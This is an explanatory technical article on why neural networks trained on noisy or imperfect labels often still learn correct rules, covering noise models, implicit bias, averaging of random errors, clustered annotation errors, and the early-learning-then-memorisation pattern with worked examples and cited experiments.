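# Biases toward simple and consistent solutions in neural networks trained on noisy or imperfect supervision

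## What noisy supervision is and why the data do not settle what a network learns

In supervised learning, a neural network learns a task from examples paired with answers, or labels, such as photographs with the names of what they show or questions with their solutions. Wrong labels in the training data are called label noise. Estimates put their share in real-world datasets at roughly 5 per cent, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), and even the standard benchmarks MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (over a million photographs) contain errors. Noisy supervision is a broader term that also covers weak teachers and unreliable rewards.

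A network often doesn't reproduce the faults in its training data. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy measured against the correct labels, can be well above the accuracy of the labels it trained on. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong, so the explanation must lie partly outside the data.

### Training on a loss

A network computes a function that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each step is θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − s∇L(θₜ₋₁), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and s is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time. Labels affect training only through L, and a mislabelled example produces an update of the same form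 as a correctly labelled one.

### How supervision goes wrong

Symmetric noise, the simplest model, makes every wrong class equally likely. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it with a noise rate τ and c classes. A label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to any given wrong class with probability τ/(c − 1). With ten classes and 40 per cent noise, 60 per cent of the labels in a class stay correct and about 4.4 per cent change to each wrong class. Reported rates can overstate the share of wrong labels, because many experiments draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one. Ketha and Ramaswamy point out in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that a corruption rate p then changes only p − p/K of the labels in a problem with K classes. "100 per cent corruption" of a ten-class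 dataset therefore leaves about one label in ten correct.

Noise can also depend on the true class; annotators mistake wolves for huskies far more often than for unrelated objects. With two classes, there are two error rates. Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that theorists typically require only that these rates sum to less than one, so one of them may exceed a half. If 60 per cent of true negatives are labelled positive and 10 per cent of true positives are labelled negative, most labels on the negatives are wrong. But 90 per cent of true positives are labelled positive, compared with only 60 per cent of true negatives, so a learner with the right threshold could still tell the classes apart.

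Input-dependent noise varies with the example. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes some crowd-labelling errors as random human slips and others as errors on examples that people find hard to classify, and the second kind looks harder to repair. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats input-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors. According to the survey, however, most methods up to 2020 assumed that errors do not depend on the input, which is a reason for caution about how far laboratory results on label noise extend.

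Sometimes the labels come from a teacher whose errors follow a pattern. Diochnos lists crowdworkers of uneven skill, hand-written labelling rules and pseudo-labels, which are an earlier model's predictions used as labels. A pseudo-labelling model may be wrong more than half the time in some part of the input space. With language models, the weak teacher is often a smaller model, and researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the stronger student outperforms its teacher. Supervision can also be a whole worked solution instead of a single label. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites experiments by Havrilla and Iyer in which language models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were highly sensitive to even small amounts of logical error that corrupted every later step.

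Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The model produces an answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer. This check may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a bad derivation that happens to reach the right number. In other setups, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested two ways of corrupting these ratings. A systematic shift barely affected performance on clean validation data because the learned thresholds between rating levels absorbed it, while random corruption lowered performance progressively. Random errors can therefore do more harm than systematic ones if the model has a parameter that can absorb the systematic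 errors.

### Seven examples, one of them wrong

In this example, each input has four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. The table below shows a training set of seven of the sixteen possible inputs, with a wrong label on 1010. The last two rows are new inputs, which are not in the training set.

| Input | Correct label | Training label | First bit, except on 1010 | First bit AND (second OR fourth) | Seven stored answers, 0 otherwise |
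|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 | new | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1 | new | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three candidates interpolate, meaning they fit every training label, including the wrong one. The rule with an exception memorises one label, meaning it fits a label that the rule itself does not predict. The compound rule needs no exception because it predicts the wrong label itself. The lookup table memorises every label. On the nine inputs outside the training set, the rule with an exception gets nine answers right, the compound rule eight and the lookup table five.

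These are only three of many. Seven labels leave nine inputs free, so 2⁹ = 512 functions fit the training set perfectly, and the training loss cannot rank them. The training set would also look exactly the same if the label on 1010 were correct, in which case the compound rule might be the true one.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a real network can end up with something like the lookup table. They took standard image classifiers, replaced every training label with a random class, and trained with the same architecture and optimiser settings as before. Each image kept the same random label throughout training.

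A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100 per cent training accuracy on random labels for CIFAR10, a dataset of 50,000 training images in ten classes, but its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent training accuracy and scored 85.75 per cent on the test images. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true labels by only a small constant factor. Networks could also fit labels attached to pure pixel noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, which is modest by practical standards, can represent any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

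The result challenges an older explanation of generalisation based on capacity. Capacity is roughly the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit, and classical learning theory guarantees that training accuracy is a fair guide to test accuracy when capacity is low. But the runs on true and random labels used the same architecture, so any measure of capacity that depends only on the architecture is the same for both and cannot explain why only the run on true labels generalised. The usual measures also fail to give a useful bound on test error. Rademacher complexity, for example, is the average success of the best function in the class at matching coin-flip labels. If the networks match them perfectly, it is near its maximum, and the resulting bound does not rule out any level of test error.

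The capacity account cannot be defended by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the reachable set were small, the network would have failed on random labels during training, which it did not. Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights, does not save the account either. With random cropping and a weight penalty, the small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on true labels, only about three points above its score without them.

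The experiments most relevant to noisy supervision are those in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted instead of jumping to chance level. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the networks captured the remaining signal and fitted the noisy part by brute force. If so, one network can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it, though with some loss of accuracy on clean data.

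### Implicit bias

An implicit bias is a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, and it comes from the architecture or the optimiser rather than being written into the loss. For example, a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5, has zero loss whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Each gradient step moves the weights along the input direction (1, 2), so the solution reached depends on the starting point. With the same data and loss, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), while descent from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8).

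This behaviour is general for linear regression. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that gradient descent converges to the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, this is the solution of smallest norm (the shortest weight vector). For linear classifiers on separable data, it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest training points. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, show that the step size also influences the outcome for one family of linear networks. Explicit regularisation gives up some fit for a simpler solution, whereas the implicit biases in these examples only select among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

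### Simple, consistent, correct

A bias toward simple solutions does not guarantee that a network learns the truth, because a solution can be simple without being true.

Whether a function counts as simple depends on the measure used. A simple function may have a short description, vary smoothly, have small weights, or have low sensitivity, meaning that flipping one input bit seldom changes the output. A set of answers is consistent if all of them follow one rule, and correct if they match the facts. A tax schedule with forty brackets is consistent but not simple. A list of the world's capitals is correct but not consistent, because no rule yields Canberra from Australia, so a model can only memorise it.

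Suppose a teacher adds numbers column by column and always forgets to carry. The teacher writes 17 + 25 = 32 and 38 + 46 = 74, but gets 12 + 34 = 46 right. This procedure is wrong, but it is consistent, and it is simpler than real addition because it leaves out a step. Popular misconceptions may be a natural example of this kind of error. Language models reproduce common human falsehoods on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this as what one would expect from a training objective with no prior toward truth.

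It is also not settled that simpler solutions generalise better. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for an individual function. They add that a function's description length depends on the language of description. Zhang and colleagues met a related problem when they solved directly for the minimum-norm solution on MNIST. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised that norm from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, which also shows that "smallest norm" means little until someone has chosen the representation.

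### What the loss favours and what a bias adds

Not every success on noisy labels needs an implicit bias to explain it. Consider two classes and labels that flip independently with probability η. A rule with clean error R disagrees with the noisy label when the rule is right and the label flipped, or when the rule is wrong and the label did not flip. The two cases add up to

(1 − R)η + R(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

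When η is below one half, this grows with R, so the rule with the fewest real errors also disagrees least with the noisy labels. Diochnos calls this the preservation of the ordering of hypotheses. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) similarly found that, with several classes, training worked in practice as long as the correct label remained the most likely one by at least a small margin.

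A model can recover correct answers from noisy labels without any preference for simplicity. Suppose the input 1010, whose correct label is 1, appeared a thousand times, each time with a fresh label that was wrong with probability 10 per cent. A lookup table that counted the labels would record about 900 ones and 100 zeros. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is lowest when the model gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.9. Reproducing each answer as often as it occurred in training is called frequency matching, and it is the baseline for measuring any preference for correct answers. On 1010, a model at this baseline is wrong one time in ten if it samples its answers, and always right if it reports the most probable one. The second result reflects only the majority label, though it can be mistaken for a preference for correct answers.

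The situation changes when 1010 occurs only once, as in the table. The plain first-bit rule then disagrees with one of the seven training labels, and each of the 512 functions that fit all seven has a lower training loss, so minimising the loss means fitting the mistake. The loss does not determine whether the mistake spreads to 1000, but an implicit bias can. Consistent errors are worse still. With the teacher who forgets to carry, the majority answer is wrong wherever a carry occurs, so more data from that teacher reinforces the error, and a bias toward short rules may reinforce it too.

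Language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without minimising a loss or changing their weights. This is called in-context learning. Someone can type the seven labelled rows into a prompt and ask for the label of 1000. The same 512 functions fit the rows, but the model still gives one answer. Its bias toward that answer comes from earlier training on other data, under a loss that never scored these seven rows as a training set. Applying a result about gradient descent on wrong labels to wrong labels in a prompt therefore requires separate evidence.

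## How random label errors cancel out

The simplest explanation of how a network learns the correct classes despite wrong labels doesn't involve a preference for simple rules. Correct labels for an input all name the same class, while random errors are spread over the others, so with enough labels the correct class is the most common one even if most labels are wrong. This explanation is sound, but "enough labels" relies on an unstated assumption about which labels the network combines.

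### When the correct class stays in front

Take K classes and symmetric noise at rate τ. For an input with an unambiguous class, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one when

1 − τ > τ/(K − 1), which rearranges to τ < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50 per cent for two classes, 90 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for the thousand classes of ImageNet. At the limit, all labels are equally likely, so they carry no information.

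Ambiguous inputs need one more step. A scrawled digit might be a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3. Write pₖ for the probability that class k is correct for a given input, and qₖ for the probability that its noisy label is k. The label is k either because the true class is k and the label survived, or because the true class is another one and the label flipped to k:

qₖ = (1 − τ)pₖ + (τ/(K − 1))(1 − pₖ) = τ/(K − 1) + (1 − τK/(K − 1))pₖ.

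The first term is the same for every class, and the factor in front of pₖ is positive exactly when τ is below (K − 1)/K. Noise below this level therefore moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With ten classes and 40 per cent noise, the probability of a 4 drops from 0.7 to about 0.43, that of a 9 drops from 0.3 to about 0.21, and that of every other digit rises from zero to about 0.04. A learner that estimates these noisy probabilities accurately and picks the class with the largest one gives the same answers as a learner that knows the clean probabilities exactly.

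### How many labels the network has to pool

Now suppose that a ten-class dataset contains 100 random labels for every clean one, and that the random labels are drawn uniformly from all ten classes, including the right one. Of every 101 labels, 11 are correct on average (the clean one and ten random ones), and each wrong class gets 10. The noise rate is 90/101, or 89.1 per cent, just inside the limit. The right class leads each wrong class by 1/101 of the labels, or about one percentage point.

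A lead this small may not show in a small sample. Among n independent labels, each one adds 1 to the right class's lead over a given wrong class with probability 11/101, subtracts 1 with probability 10/101 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected lead is n/101 and its variance is n(21/101 − 1/101²), so the standard deviation is about 0.456√n. The expected lead equals two standard deviations when n/101 = 0.912√n, which gives n ≈ 8,500. Even then, the right class has fewer labels than this wrong class about 2 per cent of the time, and any of the other eight wrong classes could also have more labels than the right one.

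If each image has 101 labels, the learner has to pool about 84 images of the same class to collect 8,500 labels. On a single image, the correct class has an expected lead of one label, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a lookup table that tallied each image separately would get most of them wrong.

The data do not mark which images belong in the same pool, so the grouping depends on the network's implicit bias. A network pools two images to the extent that a training step on one also changes its output on the other, which depends on the architecture and on what the network has learned so far. If a network pooled digits by average brightness, each pool would have plenty of labels, but they would belong to different digits and averaging them would be useless.

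### Diluting clean labels with random ones

Rolnick and colleagues ran this experiment in 2017. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which both raises the share of errors and reduces the number of correct labels. To separate the two effects, Rolnick and colleagues kept all the clean labels and added α random ones for each. In the main experiments they reused the same images, so each appeared once with its correct label and α times with a random one.

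On MNIST with α = 100, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91 per cent of the test images correctly. A 101-layer residual network reached 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 with α = 10. On ImageNet with α = 5, an 18-layer residual network had the right class among its top five answers for 70 per cent of the images. Accuracy also depended a good deal on architecture. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, lost accuracy much faster as the noise grew and reached only 40 per cent on MNIST at α = 100, with the same label counts as the convolutional network.

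Two of the controls are relevant to pooling. In the first, the researchers took 2,500 clean MNIST labels and put the random labels on other MNIST images instead of repeating the same 2,500 images. Accuracy was essentially identical, so the errors must average out across different images and not only across repeated labels on one image. In the second, random labels on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only about half as much as random labels on CIFAR-10 images, and random labels on white noise did not reduce it at all. A network that pools labels across similar images should behave this way, because it would not pool the wrong labels on white noise with the labels on pictures of horses.

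Accuracy also depended on having a critical amount of clean data. On MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. Beyond the critical amount, extra data helped little. Rolnick and colleagues report that this amount grew slightly faster than linearly with α.

The two-standard-deviation calculation predicts roughly this kind of growth, but with far fewer images. It gives about 12 clean images per class at α = 10 and 44 at α = 50, whereas the network needed about 200 and 1,000. The comparison is rough, since a two-standard-deviation lead isn't the same target as 90 per cent accuracy. Still, much of the difference presumably arises because the network also has to learn which images belong together.

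The researchers also tested how uneven the random labels could be before accuracy fell. They kept α at 20 and shifted the random labels toward particular wrong classes, with a parameter δ running from 0 (uniform noise) to 1 (the most common wrong label is as frequent as the correct one). Accuracy stayed near its level under uniform noise until δ was close to the limit of 1 given by the derivation. Errors that favoured easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors that favoured randomly chosen ones. But in all these experiments, the wrong label depended at most on the image's class, not on the individual image.

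### How gradients cancel within a batch

Rolnick and colleagues also suggested how training carries out the averaging. Under cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over one clean label and α random ones, this gradient is

(1/(1 + α))(ŷ − y) + (α/(1 + α))(ŷ − u),

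where ŷ is the prediction, y the correct label and u the vector that gives every class probability 1/K. Early in training the network gives all classes similar probabilities, so ŷ is close to u and the second term almost vanishes. The random labels have cancelled, leaving the clean gradient at 1/(1 + α) of its size. Later on, the second term pulls the predictions back toward equality. The two terms balance when, at α = 100, the right class has probability 11/101 and each wrong class 10/101. This is frequency matching.

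In a real batch the cancellation is incomplete. A batch of 128 examples at α = 100 contains only 1.3 guaranteed clean labels on average, so chance imbalances among the random labels can outweigh them. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the effective batch size. A small network became more robust as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinite batch by training on the averaged loss, accuracy did not fall as α increased. The best learning rate fell as noise rose, which makes sense because small steps average the errors over many successive batches.

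They offer cancellation only as a possible explanation, though the batch-size results support it. The pooling argument is still needed, because gradients from two images can cancel only in weights that both images depend on. Averaging is also limited when each image keeps one fixed label, because repeated passes over the data add no new errors to offset the old ones. The network may then memorise the old errors unless training stops early.

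### The same averaging with corrupted inputs

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Learning from almost nothing*. They kept every label correct but, with probability p, replaced each pixel in the training images with random noise. They then trained small fully connected networks on these images and tested them on clean ones. At p = 0.75, where a person can hardly recognise the training images, accuracy was around 80 to 90 per cent on MNIST and 70 to 80 per cent on two similar datasets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters.

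To explain this, they analysed infinitely wide networks in the limit of heavy corruption. To leading order, such a network gives class i the score

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ),

where d is the number of pixels, xₖ is pixel k of the test image, x̄ₖⁱ is the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class i, and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. The network therefore compares the test image with one average image per class and picks the best match, a nearest-class-mean rule. Depth, activation function and the type of noise affect only the size of the scores (and in unusual cases their sign). The ratio of signal to noise grows as (1 − p)²dN/C, with N training images and C classes. If half of the remaining signal disappears, the network needs four times as many images per class to compensate.

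In experiments at p = 0.97, the log-log slope of this ratio against Nd was 1.03, close to the predicted 1. These networks were wider than those that produced the headline accuracies and used a different loss and activation function. Their accuracy also began to differ noticeably from the nearest-class-mean prediction once p fell below about 0.9. The rule therefore explains learning under extreme corruption but does not fully explain the accuracy at p = 0.75.

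Wrong labels would have a similar effect on a nearest-class-mean rule, although Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not test this. If the classes are equally large, symmetric noise moves each class average toward the overall average. The difference between any two class averages keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor 1 − τK/(K − 1), which also appears in the formula for qₖ. With 100 random labels per clean one, the factor is 1/101, but the averages still give the same classifications if there are enough images to estimate them precisely. The rule averages over an entire class, so it can cancel errors well, but its bias toward a very simple template means it cannot represent a class that one average image describes badly.

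### What the consistency theorem assumes

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned the argument about ordering into a theorem. They assume that the expected absolute error in a network's estimates of the noisy probabilities qₖ, summed over the classes, goes to zero as the number of training examples goes to infinity. For any symmetric noise rate below (K − 1)/K, the network's error on clean labels then approaches the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. The proof needs little beyond the formula for qₖ. For the convergence they rely on earlier theorems, which cover networks with fewer weights than training examples, and larger networks under suitable choices of initialisation, step size and number of training steps.

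That assumption is the hardest part to satisfy, because a network whose estimates converge has already solved the pooling problem, and the theorem doesn't specify how many examples this takes. The assumption also rules out the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found, since a network that is nearly certain of every noisy label isn't estimating a probability of 11/101. In practice, the condition may be stricter than necessary. Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing it, and accuracy fell slowly until the noise rate approached the limit.

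The theorem also requires symmetric noise. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in class 0 and 40 per cent of those in class 1 are wrong. An input that belongs to class 1 with probability p then has label 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.5p, which exceeds a half only when p is above 0.8. For an input with p just below 0.8, the learner predicts 0 and is wrong almost 80 per cent of the time, whereas predicting 1 would be wrong about 20 per cent of the time. The error rate on ambiguous inputs can therefore be up to four times the Bayes error, however much data there is. If the two noise rates are known, moving the learner's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 removes this excess error.

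### When the errors gather in one place

The limit of (K − 1)/K also falls when errors go to only a few classes. If they divide evenly among s wrong classes, the right class is still the most common label as long as the noise rate is below s/(s + 1). With a single wrong class this limit is one half, even if the dataset has a thousand classes. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, found a corresponding drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CleanLab, a method that removes suspected label errors before training. At a noise rate of 60 per cent, accuracy was 81.7 per cent when the errors went to five classes and 21.7 per cent when they all went to one.

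It also matters where the errors fall among the inputs. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compared convolutional networks with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the most common label among the training examples closest to it. The networks behaved much the same way. Their output probabilities roughly matched the proportions of labels among similar training images, so a prediction was wrong when most of those images shared the same wrong label.

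Drory and colleagues tested two ways of changing 20 per cent of the labels in MNIST. Accuracy stayed at nearly 100 per cent when they spread the errors at random, but fell to about 80 per cent when they gave whole clusters of similar images the same wrong label. They give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. All the neighbours of an image inside such a cluster are mislabelled, so pooling their labels makes the network more confident in the error.

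Oyen and colleagues looked for where label errors do the most damage. On artificial two-dimensional data, they took points far from any class boundary and changed each label to the most likely wrong class. This created a false boundary in a region that had been clear and markedly reduced accuracy at noise rates of only 10 to 20 per cent. Most human errors probably do less damage, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous cases near the real boundaries.

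Uneven noise can also do less harm than even noise at some noise rates. In the CIFAR-10 test with a single wrong class and 60 per cent noise, CleanLab did better when the flips depended on the image (32.1 per cent) than when they depended only on the class. This is probably because uneven noise leaves some regions below their own tipping point even when the dataset as a whole is above it.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a general account of both kinds of damage. At each input they divide the lead of the top class over a rival under the noisy labels by its lead under the clean labels, and take the smallest such ratio over all rivals. They call the result the relative signal strength. In the case with 100 random labels per clean one it is 1/101. If the strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of the inputs, the extra error of a learner that simply minimises its mistakes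 on the noisy labels is at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and V measures the richness of the class of functions. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, though at κ = 1/101 it takes about 10,000 times as many examples to bring it down to its value on clean labels. The first term doesn't shrink. It includes the inputs where noise has put a wrong class on top, and there more labels from the same source do not help.

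Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method using only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. Priebe and colleagues had conjectured that estimating the structure of the noise would work better than ignoring it. The two positions are compatible, because the worst-case result assumes no knowledge of the noise, and the two-class example above shows how much that knowledge can help. In practice, Zhu and colleagues ignored the noise and achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR datasets with labels from human annotators. They trained a linear classifier on features that another network had learned without labels, so the noisy labels could not affect which images had similar features.

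### Realistic annotation errors

Benchmarks have begun to move away from symmetric noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that random flips don't reflect how annotators behave, and instead generates errors by degrading the inputs. Artificial errors that depend on the input can also be unrealistic. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* notes that a common method chooses wrong labels using randomly drawn directions in the data, and the resulting errors may look nothing like a medical expert's mistakes.

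Results on one kind of label noise do not always carry over to another. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tested a classifier whose quantum-circuit output layer can represent only smooth functions. At symmetric noise rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the classifier beat three other methods on all six medical image datasets. The paper does not claim the same advantage for errors that depended on the image. It explains that these errors cluster on ambiguous images and so partly follow the smooth structure of the classes, which lets a smooth function fit them.

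In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) tested both real and random label errors on one task. They asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model (VLM), to sort plots of 9,000 artificial signals into ten types, such as linear increase or cubic curve. It labelled 81.7 per cent of them correctly. A second model trained on those labels still scored 93.1 per cent on new signals. When the researchers instead made 20 per cent of the labels wrong at random, the same model scored 99.5 per cent. Both sets of labels had about the same number of errors, so most of the accuracy lost with GPT-4o's labels came from the pattern of its errors.

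The cubic curves show the difference within a single class. GPT-4o mislabeled some of them as other shapes, but most of the similar curves had correct labels, and the trained model largely avoided those mistakes. In one region, however, GPT-4o labeled most of the cubic curves as sigmoids (S-shaped curves), and the trained model learned to do the same.

Random errors did reduce performance at higher rates. With 40 per cent of the labels correct and the rest spread evenly over nine wrong classes, the trained model scored only 47.2 per cent on average, and results varied widely between runs. The correct class was still far more common than any wrong class, at 40 per cent against 6.7 per cent, which is well within the theoretical limit. By the earlier calculation, about 13 pooled labels would give the correct class a two-standard-deviation lead, and the training set had 900 signals of each type.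 The low score must therefore come from how the network trained on the labels, rather than from a shortage of them.

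## What is learned first, and what remains once the wrong labels are fitted

Averaging explains which answer a set of noisy labels supports, but not the order in which a network fits them. In most experiments, the network learns patterns shared by many examples before it memorises the wrong labels, so for part of training it gives correct answers even on training examples with wrong labels. Results later in training vary much more. Some networks lose accuracy on clean data as they memorise, some lose almost none, and some learn the rule only after fitting every wrong label.

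### One run from start to finish

According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), the networks that Arpit and colleagues described in 2017 first learned simple patterns that held across the clean data, and only later fitted the labels that contradicted those patterns. Because of this order, an example whose loss stays small probably has a correct label, and many methods for noisy data rely on this.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tracked a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, as it learned to add and then fitted wrong labels. They trained it on 40,000 four-digit additions and gave 5 per cent of them answers that were wrong in every digit. They measured performance on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, the transformer got this digit right on nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step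 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new additions.

The transformer still computed correct answers after memorising the wrong labels. Du and colleagues applied its output layer to its intermediate layers to see what each would predict. On the mislabelled additions, layer 2 gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10 per cent of the time. By layer 3, these figures were about zero and 100 per cent.

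They found something similar with questions of the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". A network that has memorised the answer doesn't need to work out who the mentor is. But when they removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal activations, it also became worse at reproducing memorised wrong answers. In both tasks, memorisation seems to build on the computation of the rule. The noise rates were 10 per cent or less, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at much higher rates.

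Pretrained language models can go through similar stages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work by Tänzer and colleagues, who trained BERT, an earlier language model, to recognise names from noisy labels. They identified fitting, settling and memorisation phases.

### Why shared patterns come first

The clearest explanation comes from kernel methods, in which the similarity between any two inputs is fixed before training. Very wide networks behave approximately like this under some conditions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, give the standard solution for training such a model on squared error. If the predictions start at zero and there is no regularisation, the error that remains on the training labels at time t is

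y − fₜ = e^(−tK) y,

where y is the vector of training labels, fₜ is the vector of predictions for the same inputs, and K is the matrix of similarities between them. Each eigenvector vᵢ of K is a pattern of values across the training set, and the error along it shrinks independently of the others:

vᵢ · (y − fₜ) = e^(−λᵢt) (vᵢ · y).

The eigenvalue λᵢ sets the speed of learning, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same relative accuracy in a tenth of the time. Researchers call this ordering spectral bias, which Rahaman and colleagues studied in neural networks in 2019.

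Suppose a training set contains ten images of one class, nine correctly labeled +1 and one wrongly labeled −1. Each image has similarity 1 to itself and 0.9 to each of the others. The pattern in which all ten predictions move together has eigenvalue 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. Every pattern that distinguishes among the images has eigenvalue 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

By time 0.5, the shared part of the predictions has covered 99 per cent of the distance to the average label of 0.8. The prediction for the mislabelled image is then about +0.70, so the model classifies it correctly. This prediction takes nearly twelve times as long, until time 5.9, to turn negative.

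The shared pattern has a large eigenvalue because ten similar images all contribute to it. The pooling of labels described in the previous section therefore also affects how quickly the model learns a pattern. But if most of the ten images had the same wrong label, the model would learn that error just as quickly.

The example also shows when memorisation does harm. A new image with similarity 0.9 to all ten training images gets a final prediction of +0.79, so the memorised label does not affect its class. A second new image is slightly closer to the mislabelled image, with similarity 0.95 to it and 0.9 to the rest. Its prediction is +0.74 at time 0.5 but ends at −0.10, in the wrong class. Stopping early keeps the second image in the right class and does not change the class of the first.

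### How wrong labels take over the gradient

In 2020, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a linear classifier can show the same two stages. Their data form two clouds of points centred on v and −v, and have nearly as many dimensions as there are training examples. With cross-entropy loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between its predicted probability and its label.

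Suppose 20 of 100 training examples are mislabelled. The classifier starts by giving both classes a probability of 0.5, so the gap between label and prediction is 0.5 for every example. The correct labels contribute 80 × 0.5 = 40 to the update and the wrong ones contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 in the opposite direction, so the classifier moves toward the true separation. Once it gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the correct labels contribute 80 × 0.05 = 4 and the wrong ones 20 × 0.95 = 19. The two contributions are equal when the probability is 0.8, which is the fraction of labels that are correct. This is called frequency matching.

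In high dimensions, however, the classifier has enough directions at right angles to v to fit each wrong label separately, and Liu and colleagues prove that it eventually fits all of them. Since this happens in a linear model, neither early learning nor memorisation requires a deep network.

They used this analysis to design a penalty that preserves early learning. The new loss is

L = L_CE + (λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ · tᵢ),

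where L_CE is the cross-entropy, n is the number of examples, pᵢ is the vector of predicted probabilities for example i, tᵢ is a running average of the network's earlier predictions for it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The extra term is lowest when the network agrees with its earlier predictions. On correctly labelled examples, it keeps the gradient from vanishing, and on mislabelled ones it counteracts the wrong label.

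On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the clean accuracy of a 34-layer residual network from 81.9 to 89.2 per cent with 40 per cent symmetric noise, and from 53.8 to 73.9 per cent with 80 per cent noise. The penalty can only preserve what the network learned early, so if the early predictions contain an error, the running average will tend to preserve that too.

Restricting how much of the network can change may have a similar effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Kim and colleagues, who found that training only a small number of weights was generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20 to 60 per cent. They attributed this to its limited capacity for memorisation.

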